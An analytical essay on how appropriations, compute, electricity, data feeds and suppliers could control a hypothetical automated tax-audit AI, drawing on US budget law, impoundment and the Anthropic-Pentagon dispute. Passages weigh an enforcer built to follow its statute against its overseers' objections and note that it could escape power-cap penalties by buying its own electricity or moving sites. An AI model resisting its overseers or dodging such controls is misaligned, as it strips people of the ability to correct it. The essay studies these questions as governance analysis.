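# Budget, Compute and Hardware as Levers over Automated Enforcement Institutions

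## What an automated enforcer needs to keep running, and who provides it

An automated enforcer is an institution in which AI systems do most of the work of enforcing a set of rules. They look for breaches, judge whether a breach took place and impose the penalty. People may have written the rules and may hear an occasional appeal, but no official decides anything in an ordinary case. No such institution exists yet, but many agencies use AI for one stage, usually detection, and leave the rest to staff.

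The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is probably the best-documented of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, found that the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in its first public list in August 2022. Part of that rise comes from late listing, since the IRS had started dozens of the projects earlier. Of the 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, a model gives a tax return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official then decides whether to proceed. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, audited the models that two IRS divisions use to choose which returns, and which issues within them, to examine.

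Software also runs the last stage of the process, in which the IRS automatically sends collection notices and warnings of asset seizure (Accounting Today, 2025). People still do most of the middle stage, judging the case, but fewer are left to do it. Money (2026) reported that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff and plans to use more AI and fewer human auditors. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written by a group of legal scholars and published in Lawfare, judged that the newest AI systems had yet to transform how the US executive branch works, but expected that they eventually would.

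Government spending on AI is growing fast, and very little of it goes to civilian agencies. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched US federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new ones between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion under them, and their potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for all civilian agencies. The search probably missed some contracts because, as IRS procurement officials told GAO, a contract can buy AI without using the phrase. A tax enforcer would be a small customer in this market. The two IRS units that do the most with AI spent over $58 million on it in fiscal year 2024, excluding maintenance and some staff costs.

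### A tax-audit AI and the three parties around it

Suppose a legislature creates a tax-audit AI by statute. The system reads every tax return, compares it with what banks and employers reported, and opens an audit whenever it estimates that someone has underpaid by more than $10,000. It requests documents, decides how much the taxpayer owes and orders collection. No official may pick a target or excuse one.

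The founders are the legislators who wrote that statute. They want the rule to apply in thirty years as it did on the first day, including to people who by then have powerful friends. The successors are whoever controls the budget later. They may agree with the founders, or they may have won an election by promising fewer audits. Either way, they have to pay for a machine they did not design.

A budget cut interferes with the goal an automated enforcer is instructed to pursue, and how the enforcer responds depends on how its builders designed it. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare expect developers, unless the law requires otherwise, to optimise AI officials for obedience to their superiors and ultimately to the president. A tax-audit AI built that way would obey whoever held the office next. Founders who want their rule to last would instead ask for a system that follows the statute even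 when the people in charge object. If *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is right that AI-based institutions could one day pursue a fixed goal for millions of years unless something outside stopped them, a withheld budget is the most ordinary thing that might stop them.

### The inputs

The tax-audit AI needs money and the things money buys. The table lists each input, its provider, and what happens when the provider stops supplying it. The times for chips, power and parts are rough because they depend on how the operator built the site.

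| Input | Who provides it | How soon a cut bites | Can the enforcer store it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | The legislature grants it; the budget office releases it | When the next contract or payroll falls due | Only if the law lets it keep a balance |
| Chips | Chip makers, or a cloud company that rents out computing | Rented: when the contract ends. Owned: over years | Yes, if it owns them |
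| Electricity | A utility, often through the data-centre operator | At once, without backup | Barely; batteries and generator fuel last hours or days |
| Data feeds | Taxpayers, banks, employers, other agencies | At the next filing season; model quality declines more slowly | Old records yes, new ones no |
| Replacement parts | Makers of servers and cooling equipment | Gradually, as machines fail | Yes, as a stockpile |
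| Software upkeep | Staff, contractors, software vendors | Over months, or at once if the tax law changes | No, because it is work that somebody does as the need arises |

A legislature can take back money it has granted, although money looks like the easiest of these resources to store. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend by 2031. Later laws cancelled or blocked about two-thirds of it, and according to GAO roughly $25.9 billion remained.

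Whether the enforcer owns its chips matters a great deal. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI projects involved an outside contract of some kind, and in late 2024 the agency was moving models from its own machines to cloud platforms. The Treasury paused that plan for reassessment in 2025. An agency that completes such a move pays a subscription for computing it used to run on its own equipment. One IRS contract, for example, covers licences for a platform that supports a data warehouse and several AI projects. Since the Treasury began requiring Secretary-level approval for new spending, the contract has come up for renewal every six months, and officials have to justify it each time. A similar arrangement for the tax-audit AI would give the successors two chances a year to switch it off without a vote.

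The tax-audit AI needs two kinds of data. It checks returns against bank and employer reports, which successors could cut off by repealing the duty to report, without touching the enforcer itself. It also learns from the outcomes of past audits. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with too little data to retrain models when the tax law changed, and in May 2025 one official said that his team could not validate a new project because too few staff were left to collect the audit information. A fully automated enforcer would produce its own audit outcomes, but a system that trains on its own verdicts has no way to detect its errors. Courts or human auditors would still have to supply some of the outcomes.

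The most dramatic IRS evidence concerns software upkeep. In January 2025 a team under the agency's Chief Technology Officer supported 11 AI projects. By May half of the team's staff had left, the agency had let two staffing contracts expire, and support for 10 of the 11 projects had stopped or paused. These were trial projects, such as tools that write code, and no daily audit work depended on them. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly development stops than of how soon a working system breaks down. Software upkeep is also the input whose importance is most likely to change, because AI systems can do part of the maintenance, and an enforcer that maintained its own code would need fewer of the kind of staff whose departure hurt the IRS.

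### Starving and steering

Starving an enforcer means cutting its inputs until it does less or stops, as when successors halve the computing budget of the tax-audit AI. Steering it means changing which cases it takes, or how it decides them, by granting, withholding or setting conditions on inputs. Successors steer the tax-audit AI if they fund it in full but add a clause that no money may go to audits of farms. The AI then can't audit farms, even though the founding statute still covers everyone alike.

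Some inputs are better than others for steering an enforcer. A utility can cut power to a building, but not to farm audits alone. Money can be earmarked for particular uses, and data can also be restricted by type. For example, a legislature could end bank reporting for one class of account and keep it for the rest. Compute falls in between. A bare chip runs whatever its owner loads onto it, but a company that rents out a finished AI model can set terms of use. Denford and colleagues mention that Anthropic, an AI company, refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that the defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

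Starving an enforcer is not always distinct from steering it. A smaller reasoning budget, meaning less compute for each case, looks like starving, but it also changes who gets away with what if complicated returns take the most compute and rich people file the most complicated returns. The law is also unsettled on how far deliberate steering may go. One open question listed in Lawfare is how tightly Congress may limit the workings of government AI through conditions on its purchase.

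### From appropriation to payment

Starving and steering both happen mostly through the budget. The steps described here are American; other countries arrange them differently, though most have some version of each. The US Constitution allows no money out of the Treasury without an appropriation. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that an appropriation is authority to commit the government to payments and draw on the Treasury, and that it does not set aside any particular cash.

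1. Congress passes the appropriation. It lets the tax agency spend up to, say, $200 million on automated audits, usually within one year.
2. Congress may add a rider, a clause that requires or forbids a particular use of the money. The ban on auditing farms would go here.
3. The president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), releases the money in portions, generally by quarter or by project. Budget officials call this apportionment. OMB can attach a footnote that makes a sum available only after the agency has taken some specified action.
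4. The agency signs contracts and hires people. Each binding commitment is an obligation. Under the Antideficiency Act officials may not commit more than Congress has granted, or break a condition that Congress has set.
5. The Treasury pays the bills as they fall due. After the spending period ends, the agency can make no new commitments, but for five more years it can pay for the ones it has already made.

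The footnotes in step 3 let the executive steer spending without any new law. Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) records legislators' worry that OMB might use its releases of funds to impose the president's policies. From 2022 Congress required OMB to publish these releases. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, however, the president may only delay spending for a time or ask Congress to cancel it, and may not simply refuse to spend. Agency heads can also often move money between programmes within one account, so they could quietly shift money from the tax-audit AI to something else unless Congress has restricted such moves. In 2023, for example, the Department of Homeland Security had to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before it cut a programme's funds by 10 percent or more.

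Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the agency could not use the money its tax-audit AI brings in to keep the AI running, because agencies must hand what they collect to the Treasury. Stiff describes the law that requires this as a way of keeping agencies dependent on Congress.

A lapse occurs when an appropriation expires and Congress has not passed a new one. Officials may then make no new commitments, and staff must stop work, with exceptions such as protecting life and property or work that other money already covers. The American government entered a lapse on 1 October 2025. Under the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Lapsed Appropriations Contingency Plan* (2025), all 74,299 employees stayed at work for the first five business days, paid with money from the Inflation Reduction Act. The agency then began sending home up to 34,000 people, as Accounting Today's *IRS closes 'most operations'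 as shutdown continues* (2025) reported. Audits stopped, as did other collection work that needed staff. The agency kept its computers running at a minimal level to prevent data loss.

The IRS could still send automated notices, including notices that it intended to seize property, while most of the people who answer letters about audits were away. By one estimate in Accounting Today, the division that audits large businesses was losing 74 percent of its staff and the small-business division 67 percent. *IRS Issues Plan for Operations During a Potential Government Shutdown* (2025), published by New Jersey's society of accountants (NJCPA), reports that the national accountants' institute reminded the IRS of a similar problem in the 2019 shutdown, when the agency sent automated collection notices to taxpayers who had no way to resolve them while audits and appeals were suspended.

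So a funding lapse took away the people first and left the automated part running. This only partly applies to an automated enforcer. Sending form letters costs almost nothing, but an AI that reads documents and judges cases uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. If the agency had committed last year's money to a cloud contract, the tax-audit AI would run until the contract ended. If the agency paid as it went, the AI would stop, or run for a while on the supplier's credit. The human appeals desk would probably close first in either case.

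### Why the founders should worry

Regimes that want their rules to outlast them have had to rely on people, who change their minds, retire, or take bribes. An automated enforcer might remove much of that problem, but it would still need supplies from people who may no longer share the regime's goals.

In the American system, a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, but an annual appropriation ends unless both houses renew it. Successors who lack the votes to repeal the tax-audit statute may therefore need only one chamber to leave it without funds. An autocracy has no such vote, but whoever controls the treasury after the founder dies must also be willing to pay.

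Founders who expect a later government to cut off an enforcer's money or hardware can grant it funds for many years at once, let it fund itself from its own income, or stockpile chips and spare parts. If these measures work, they protect the enforcer from every later government, including one with good reason to shut it down, for instance because it has been auditing the wrong people for a decade.

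## The case that whoever votes the money controls the enforcer

The belief that whoever controls the money controls the enforcer grew out of a fear of armies. In seventeenth-century England the army could impose the king's will on the country, including Parliament, so after the Revolution of 1688 Parliament funded it only for short periods. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The first Mutiny Act, passed the same year, allowed courts-martial to punish mutiny and desertion with death, but it lasted only a few months. Parliament kept renewing it, usually for a year at a time, well into the nineteenth century. The army therefore depended on Parliament every year for both its pay and the legal basis for its discipline.

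Pay seems to have mattered more than the Mutiny Act. Parliament let the Act lapse for a few years around 1700, and the army carried on without it. But when Parliament decided in 1699 to keep only 7,000 men in England, all of them native subjects, William III had to send his Dutch Guards home. In *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, Bagenstos traces the American appropriations system to Parliament's short-term grants. Because the king's money kept running out, he had to call Parliament regularly and negotiate with it, which often led to concessions.

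A tax-audit AI could depend in the same way on two annual votes, one to fund its chips and one to give its penalties legal force. If the second vote failed, the system might keep sending demands, but no taxpayer would have to pay them.

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but not fund them for more than two years at a time. Two years is also the term of the House of Representatives, so each newly elected House would have to decide whether to keep paying for the army. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy or for civilian agencies, though Congress has mostly funded them a year at a time from the beginning.

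James Madison gave the general argument in Federalist 58 (1788), an essay written to win support for the Constitution. He called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. The House could refuse to fund the government until the Senate and the president gave way. Madison saw that a refusal would hurt the House too, since its members also need a working government. He expected the other side to yield first, because a few prominent officials would feel more disgraced by a stalled government than a large assembly would.

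Madison's bargaining argument is probably stronger for a tax-audit AI than for an army. Few legislators would leave troops unpaid in wartime, but many might be willing to leave an unpopular auditor without chips for a year. Unpaid soldiers may also mutiny or loot, whereas a data centre that loses its funding stops running.

### Six tools, in money and in compute

Modern legislatures have at least six ways to use the money vote, and all of them have some equivalent in compute.

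The simplest budget lever is the total amount granted. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and an average audit takes 20 chip-hours, a grant of $200 million buys 100 million chip-hours, or five million audits. If Congress halves the grant, the tax-audit AI can do half as many audits, or the same number with half the compute for each. A legislature that sets only a total leaves that choice to whoever configures the system.

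A line item sets money aside for one purpose. Congress could, for instance, cap the chip-hours for each region or type of taxpayer. In American budget law, a line item usually also limits spending on its purpose, because GAO and the courts usually treat a specific appropriation as the only permitted source of money for that purpose. Bagenstos describes a 1924 ruling about the jail in Nome, Alaska. Court officials wanted to repair it from a general fund for federal jails, whose wording would have covered the work. The head of GAO refused because an earlier law had set aside court fines and fees for jails in Alaska. On the same reasoning, a $2 million line for computing on farm audits would probably bar the tax agency from spending any more on that computing, even if it had money left in its general audit account.

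A rider could forbid running a trained model on a whole class of cases. To exempt farms, the operator would filter out farm tax returns before they reach the model. The filter has to recognise a farm without using the model, so it would probably look for the schedule on which Americans report farm income. Some people who aren't farmers would then have a reason to file that schedule.

Riders also tend to expire, because courts presume that a clause in a spending law lasts for one fiscal year unless Congress is extremely clear that it lasts longer. A federal appeals court held that one public housing rider applied only to 1999, even though it covered money "in this Act or any other Act" and included the word "hereafter". To protect farms permanently, legislators would have to win the same vote every year or amend the tax-audit statute.

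The expiry date may be the most powerful of the six, because it lets later legislators stop the enforcer without the votes to repeal its statute. The compute equivalent would be cloud credits that lapse on 30 September or chips that need a new licence key each year. The effect is weaker in practice, because Congress often extends last year's funding when it can't agree on a new budget. Congress can also give up this lever by funding an agency for several years at once, as it did for the immigration agencies in 2025.

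Reporting duties work better on machines than on people. Nobody knows exactly how human auditors spend their time, but a data centre can log every chip-hour by region and type of case, so a committee could see within days that farm audits had doubled. Legislators also use reports to influence decisions in advance. Before an agency moves money from one purpose to another, it generally asks both parties' leaders on the appropriations committees for approval. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give its committees a formal veto, but agencies have mostly kept asking, because the same committees write next year's budget.

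That habit is an example of the sixth tool, the threat. Bagenstos quotes the political scientist Richard Fenno, who wrote in 1966 that an agency's most obvious way to stay on good terms with its committee is to do what the committee tells it every year. The legal scholar Kate Stith made the related point that an agency's own officials apply spending limits as they go, so nobody has to sue to enforce them.

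It's unclear how well the threat carries over to an automated enforcer. O'Keefe (2026) points out in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that government AI systems would not fear criminal liability or worry about their reputations after leaving office. The tax-audit AI wouldn't fear a budget hearing unless its builders had given it a concern for its own funding, which seems risky. The threat would have to work on the people around the system, such as the agency head and the vendor hoping to renew its contract. The other five tools don't depend on anyone's fear, because measures such as a filter or an expired licence key work on the machine itself.

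### The theory of legislative dominance

In the 1980s political scientists turned these observations into a theory of legislative dominance, which holds that agencies mostly do what the legislature wants even when it appears to ignore them. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued for it in 1983 with a study of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The common view then was that Congress had lost control of its agencies, since it held few serious hearings, seldom changed budgets sharply and confirmed most nominees with little debate.

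Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in full control would look much the same. Agency heads who know what their committee will punish avoid doing it, so the committee rarely has to punish anybody. A quiet committee is therefore poor evidence for either view, and a test has to look at what an agency does after its committee's views change. The FTC had been aggressive for much of the 1970s, and around 1980 Congress turned against it. Many people read this as a belated attempt to rein in a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been following its Senate overseers all along, and that new members with different views had since replaced them. Scholars have since tested the theory on other agencies' enforcement records.

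Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast complicated this argument in 1987. Punishing an agency after the fact is slow, because legislators first have to notice the problem and then agree on a response. They can avoid this by writing procedures into the founding law, such as whom the agency must consult and who bears the burden of proof. These procedures tilt later decisions towards the groups that backed the law, even after the legislators who wrote it have left office.

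Procedures help an automated enforcer's founders, who could write them into its software, where they would probably bind more tightly than they bind an official. Annual funding helps the founders' successors, and it looks stronger when the two conflict, because successors can leave every procedure in place and still pay for too few chip-hours to apply them.

### Approving each deployment

In May 2026, O'Keefe proposed giving Congress control over more than funding. Congress would list some government functions as Protected Use Cases and ban AI from them by default. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use an AI system for one of them, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan covering the models, the safeguards, the test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could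 amend the plan and approve it by passing an ordinary law. Narrow AI systems, testing and development would be exempt.

Officials who knowingly broke the ban and vendors who knowingly helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe modelled these penalties on those in the Antideficiency Act.

His main reason is scale. The Senate confirms only senior officials because one bad clerk can do only limited damage. If a few AI systems came to do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. He also doubts that Congress can write rules in advance for every choice in an AI system's design, and thinks legislators would find it easier to judge a specific system.

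The proposal has a precedent in army budgets. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. Congress could also set how many chips the tax-audit AI may use and how much compute it may use on each return. O'Keefe similarly suggests that Congress could limit the scale of a deployment at first and expand it as confidence grows.

Civil tax audits are not on his list, so Congress would have to add them. The effect on the founders would depend mostly on whether the approval had an end date. Without one, the founders would need to win only a single vote, as with a judge's confirmation, and their successors would need a new law to undo it. O'Keefe would let Congress use sunset clauses freely in risky cases, and Congress would then have to keep renewing the approval, much as Parliament had to renew the Mutiny Act.

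O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress is a poor judge of complicated technology. He proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, split between majority and minority staff, but admits that it probably wouldn't end congressional inaction. Gridlock would keep new AI systems out of protected functions, which may be what he wants. It could also shut down a good system if Congress were too gridlocked to renew it before its sunset date.

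### When the president won't spend the money

All of this assumes that the government spends the money Congress appropriates, which it often has not done since January 2025. Bagenstos describes how the second Trump administration froze grants, cancelled thousands of them and cut staff until agencies could barely work. According to GAO, one small agency that funds museums and libraries spent about 19 percent of its appropriation.

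The president can ask Congress to cancel spending it has approved, and the administration may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. The Senate can approve the cancellation with a simple majority, although annual spending bills generally need 60 votes. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion this way, with only Republican votes. This already weakens the protection that a bipartisan budget deal gives an enforcer, because a majority party could agree to fund the tax-audit AI to win the other side's votes and then cancel the money without them.

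In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel funds that have fewer than 45 days left, then withholds them until they expire. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that the money is therefore lost if Congress does nothing, when normally it would be spent. President Trump used the method in August 2025 on nearly $5 billion of foreign aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). He used it again on 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, on about $810 million, most of it for services to refugees and other non-citizens. The House had already left Washington until November.

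GAO holds that pocket rescissions are illegal. The Impoundment Control Act requires the administration to release the money unless Congress cancels it within 45 days. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* argues that Congress itself chooses when money expires, so letting it expire respects the power of the purse. An analysis in Lawfare (2025) found merit on both sides and called the method a loophole that Congress should have closed. GAO's reading seems better, since Congress wrote the act to stop presidents from refusing to spend. But the act does not directly address what happens when the fiscal year ends before the 45 days are up.

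The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are legal. In 2025 a district judge blocked the cancellation of the foreign aid, but the Supreme Court lifted that order because the groups that sued probably had no right to enforce the spending through that kind of lawsuit. The appeal ended in February 2026 without a ruling on the method. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute critical of the administration, notes that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

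The 2026 cancellation drew new lawsuits within days, including one from California and six other states (Berg, 2026, *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds*). One judge temporarily kept $56 million in housing support from expiring (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026, *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation*). The rest of the money lapsed on 30 September, and the lawsuits had barely begun by early October.

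Other funding cases have gone better for the people who sued. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in a dispute over research grants, so $59 million in funding continued. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that those researchers could sue in an ordinary federal court because they had a free-speech claim, while other grant holders have to seek damages in a special claims court. The same month, a judge in Rhode Island struck down the housing department's new conditions on about $4 billion of homelessness money, as IBTimes UK's *Trump's Housing Rules Risked Penalising Domestic Abuse Shelters* reported.

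An automated enforcer would probably get less help from the courts than these grant holders did. A shelter that loses its grant can show a judge what it has lost. If the tax-audit AI loses its chips, the loss falls on the public, and Bagenstos notes that judges often turn away people who sue over money meant to benefit everyone. Courts also generally refuse to review how an agency divides a lump sum. Litigation is slow too. *States Say Trump Can't Limit Funding Freeze Injunction* (Setty, 2026) reports that states were still fighting in late October 2026 over a funding freeze from January 2025. A year without computing could ruin an enforcer well before a case like that ended.

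### The lever in the budget office

Impoundment is strong evidence against the claim that Congress controls an enforcer by voting its money, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that whoever pays an enforcer controls it. The museum and library agency shrank because the president, not Congress, withheld its money.

Super (2026), in *The Power of the Purse III*, argues that control over agency funding has moved to the president's budget office, OMB. Its director, Russell Vought, has made clear that agencies must please his office to get their money. Congress required funds to be released in portions so that agencies wouldn't run out before the end of the year. OMB now withholds some portions until it approves a spending plan, and it demands advance notice of some fairly small payments. Through such a plan, OMB could tell the tax agency not to audit farms, without a vote in Congress.

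For a while Congress could not see how OMB was using this power. The office took its public database of releases offline in March 2025 and restored it only after a court ordered it to. It then moved much of the detail into the spending plans, and more litigation forced it to publish the final versions. A reporting duty evidently needs a court, or someone else with power over the budget office, to enforce it.

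The threat of punishment from Congress has also lost force. Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues (2026), in *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law*, counted agencies' requests for formal GAO rulings on whether they could spend money in a certain way. Two decades ago agencies made these requests regularly. Their share of all requests fell to 30 percent under the first Trump administration, and they have made none so far under the second. Agencies may still ask informally. The number of formal requests had also been falling since the George W. Bush years, so the budget office can't be the whole explanation.

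Bagenstos thinks that courts can't solve the problem and that Congress should reclaim its own power, for example through the next spending bill. Congress has mostly declined to do so. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, Republican leaders refused to restore the foreign aid cancelled in 2025 or to ban requests to cancel funds late in the year.

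Weingast and Moran's argument applies here too, because a quiet majority may have lost control or may not mind the result. Some Republican members praised the 2026 cancellation, while senior appropriators from both parties called it illegal, so each explanation probably fits some members. Pressure sometimes works. In the summer of 2025 the administration released more than $5 billion of school funding after lawsuits and complaints from both parties.

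Congress and the president can each cut off the tax-audit AI's funding, which is worse for its founders than if only one of them could. Money that the agency has already committed to a cloud contract is safer from a pocket rescission, but OMB can release funds so slowly that little of it is committed by September. The expiry date that gives Congress its hold over the enforcer also lets a president withhold money until it lapses. To prevent this, the founders would have to grant money that never expires, and they would then lose the yearly vote as well.

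The shift can also protect an enforcer from Congress. In 2019 Trump asked for $5.7 billion for a border wall and Congress granted $1.375 billion. He then announced he had found up to $8.1 billion, mostly in military accounts. Lower courts ruled against parts of the plan, but the Supreme Court let spending continue during one of the main cases. The diversion ended only when President Biden took office in 2021. A president who liked the tax-audit AI might use the same method to keep it running for a year or two after Congress refused to pay for it.

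## The case that suppliers of chips, power and data hold the stronger lever

A president who diverted military money to the tax-audit AI would still need a supplier willing to sell it computing power. The United States had a similar problem in the Second World War, when Congress gave the armed forces more money than the economy could turn into weapons. By 1943 officials were allotting steel, copper and aluminium directly, because having the money for an order no longer guaranteed delivery.

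The argument for suppliers generalises from cases like that one. Money matters to an enforcer only because it buys scarce things, so whoever can refuse to sell them controls the enforcer.

### Why chips are easy to control

Sastry, Heim and others (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms:

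- Compute is detectable. Thousands of specialised chips in one place need a large building, heavy cooling and a lot of power, so outsiders can find them.
- It is excludable. Only one owner can hold a given chip, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips, measure how many operations they perform per second, and cap the total.
- A concentrated industry makes it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest layers.

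These reasons apply best to the huge clusters that train new models. An enforcer that only runs a trained model needs much less hardware. The tax-audit AI's 100 million chip-hours a year amount to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the tax-audit AI would need about 16 megawatts, a twentieth of the site's capacity. The local utility would notice a customer of that size, but rules written for the largest users might not cover it.

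*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide system for blocking dangerous training runs. One threshold it mentions is a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second. With current chips, the tax-audit AI would probably reach between a tenth and a third of that. The paper also warns that fixed thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. A legislature that capped the enforcer's chip-hours would have the same problem, because software that halved the compute needed per audit would let the enforcer do twice as many audits under the same cap.

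Chip makers also lose most of their control over a chip once they have sold it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would extend that control with chips that need a licence to operate, but they concede that some of the hardware changes they propose aren't ready for use, so for now chip makers can only refuse future orders.

### Scoring the inputs

Resource dependence theory gives a way to compare chips with the enforcer's other inputs. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set it out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which argued that organisations tend to comply with outsiders whose resources they depend on. Outsiders have the most control when the resource is critical, when they have discretion over who gets it and how, and when the organisation has few alternatives. A critical resource need not be expensive. Pfeffer and Salancik noted that electricity is a small part of an office's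 spending, yet few offices could work without it.

The table applies the three conditions to an American tax-audit AI with ordinary annual funding. It also lists the trained model as a separate input, because an agency may rent one from an AI company.

| Input | Critical? | Can the provider refuse? | Few alternatives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Yes | Yes: Congress, and in practice the president's budget office | Yes, if the agency must hand what it collects to the Treasury |
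| Chips | Yes | Yes for new sales and rentals, no for chips the agency owns | Partly: few makers, but many cloud companies |
| Electricity | Yes, immediately | Rarely; utilities generally have to serve customers who pay | Partly: generators, or a second site |
| Data feeds | Yes | Banks and employers can't while the law compels them; Congress can repeal the law | Yes, for new records |
| Replacement parts | Only over time | Yes | Partly: spares and second-hand parts |
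| Software upkeep | Over months | Yes: staff can leave and vendors can stop | Partly: other contractors, or AI tools |
| Trained model | Yes | Yes | No: several companies sell one, and some publish theirs |

Only money and data meet all three conditions, and Congress has discretion over both. So for an American enforcer, the theory supports the power of the purse more than the suppliers' leverage. The result would differ for a tax agency in a country without its own chip or AI industry, because American export controls could close off most of its alternatives at once.

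Suppliers also have less reason than legislators to use their lever. A legislator can win votes by cutting an unpopular auditor's budget, whereas a cloud company that turns away a $200 million customer loses the revenue.

Suppliers often depend on their customers as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which is also a competitor. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and an agency that rented Claude would be indirectly exposed to a cancellation. But according to International Business Times UK, a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, brought in 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by cancelling.

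### Electricity limits as a penalty

Withholding power or compute could also be used to punish an AI system that breaks the rules. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) argues that all enforcement comes down to controlling flows of energy and information. A prison restricts a person's access to both. For a machine, energy means electrical power and compute, and information means access to data, networks and physical devices.

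On this view, an overseer can fit the penalty to the breach. A minor breach might lead to a limit on kilowatt-hours or compute. Switching the machine off would be the equivalent of a life sentence, but it can be reversed if the verdict turns out to be wrong. The overseer can also measure the machine's compute use from outside without understanding its reasoning.

Graduated penalties are an old idea in the study of institutions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists them among the eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting arrangements for sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In Ostrom's cases, fellow users or accountable officials imposed the penalties. Wiles doesn't settle who would set the limits for a machine.

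Suppose a court finds that the tax-audit AI has wrongly audited thousands of people. The court could cap the system's electricity use, which is about 140 gigawatt-hours a year at full load, at 105, enough for 3.75 million of its five million audits, and lower the cap if the errors continued. This would reduce the damage, but, like the threat of a budget cut, it would deter only a system whose builders had made it care about its inputs. It would also spare some tax evaders an audit, so part of the penalty would fall on the public.

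Wiles says the main assumption is that people keep control of the machine's power outlets. In practice the outlets would belong to a data-centre operator, whose business is to keep the power on, so a power cap would also have to be legally binding on the operator. An enforcer that could buy its own electricity or move its work to another site would escape the penalty. Wiles tested whether legal rules written as code gave the right answers for a robot guard dog, but not whether power limits change how a machine behaves. Wiles also says that none of the paper's measures solves enforcement in general.

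### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies an enforcer's model can influence the enforcer more precisely than its electric utility can. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the best evidence so far of how effective that influence is.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude also ran on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defence contractor. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the dispute between Anthropic and the department to a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

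The government responded on 27 February and 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

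Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August the California court set aside the designation made under one of them and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute is about sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

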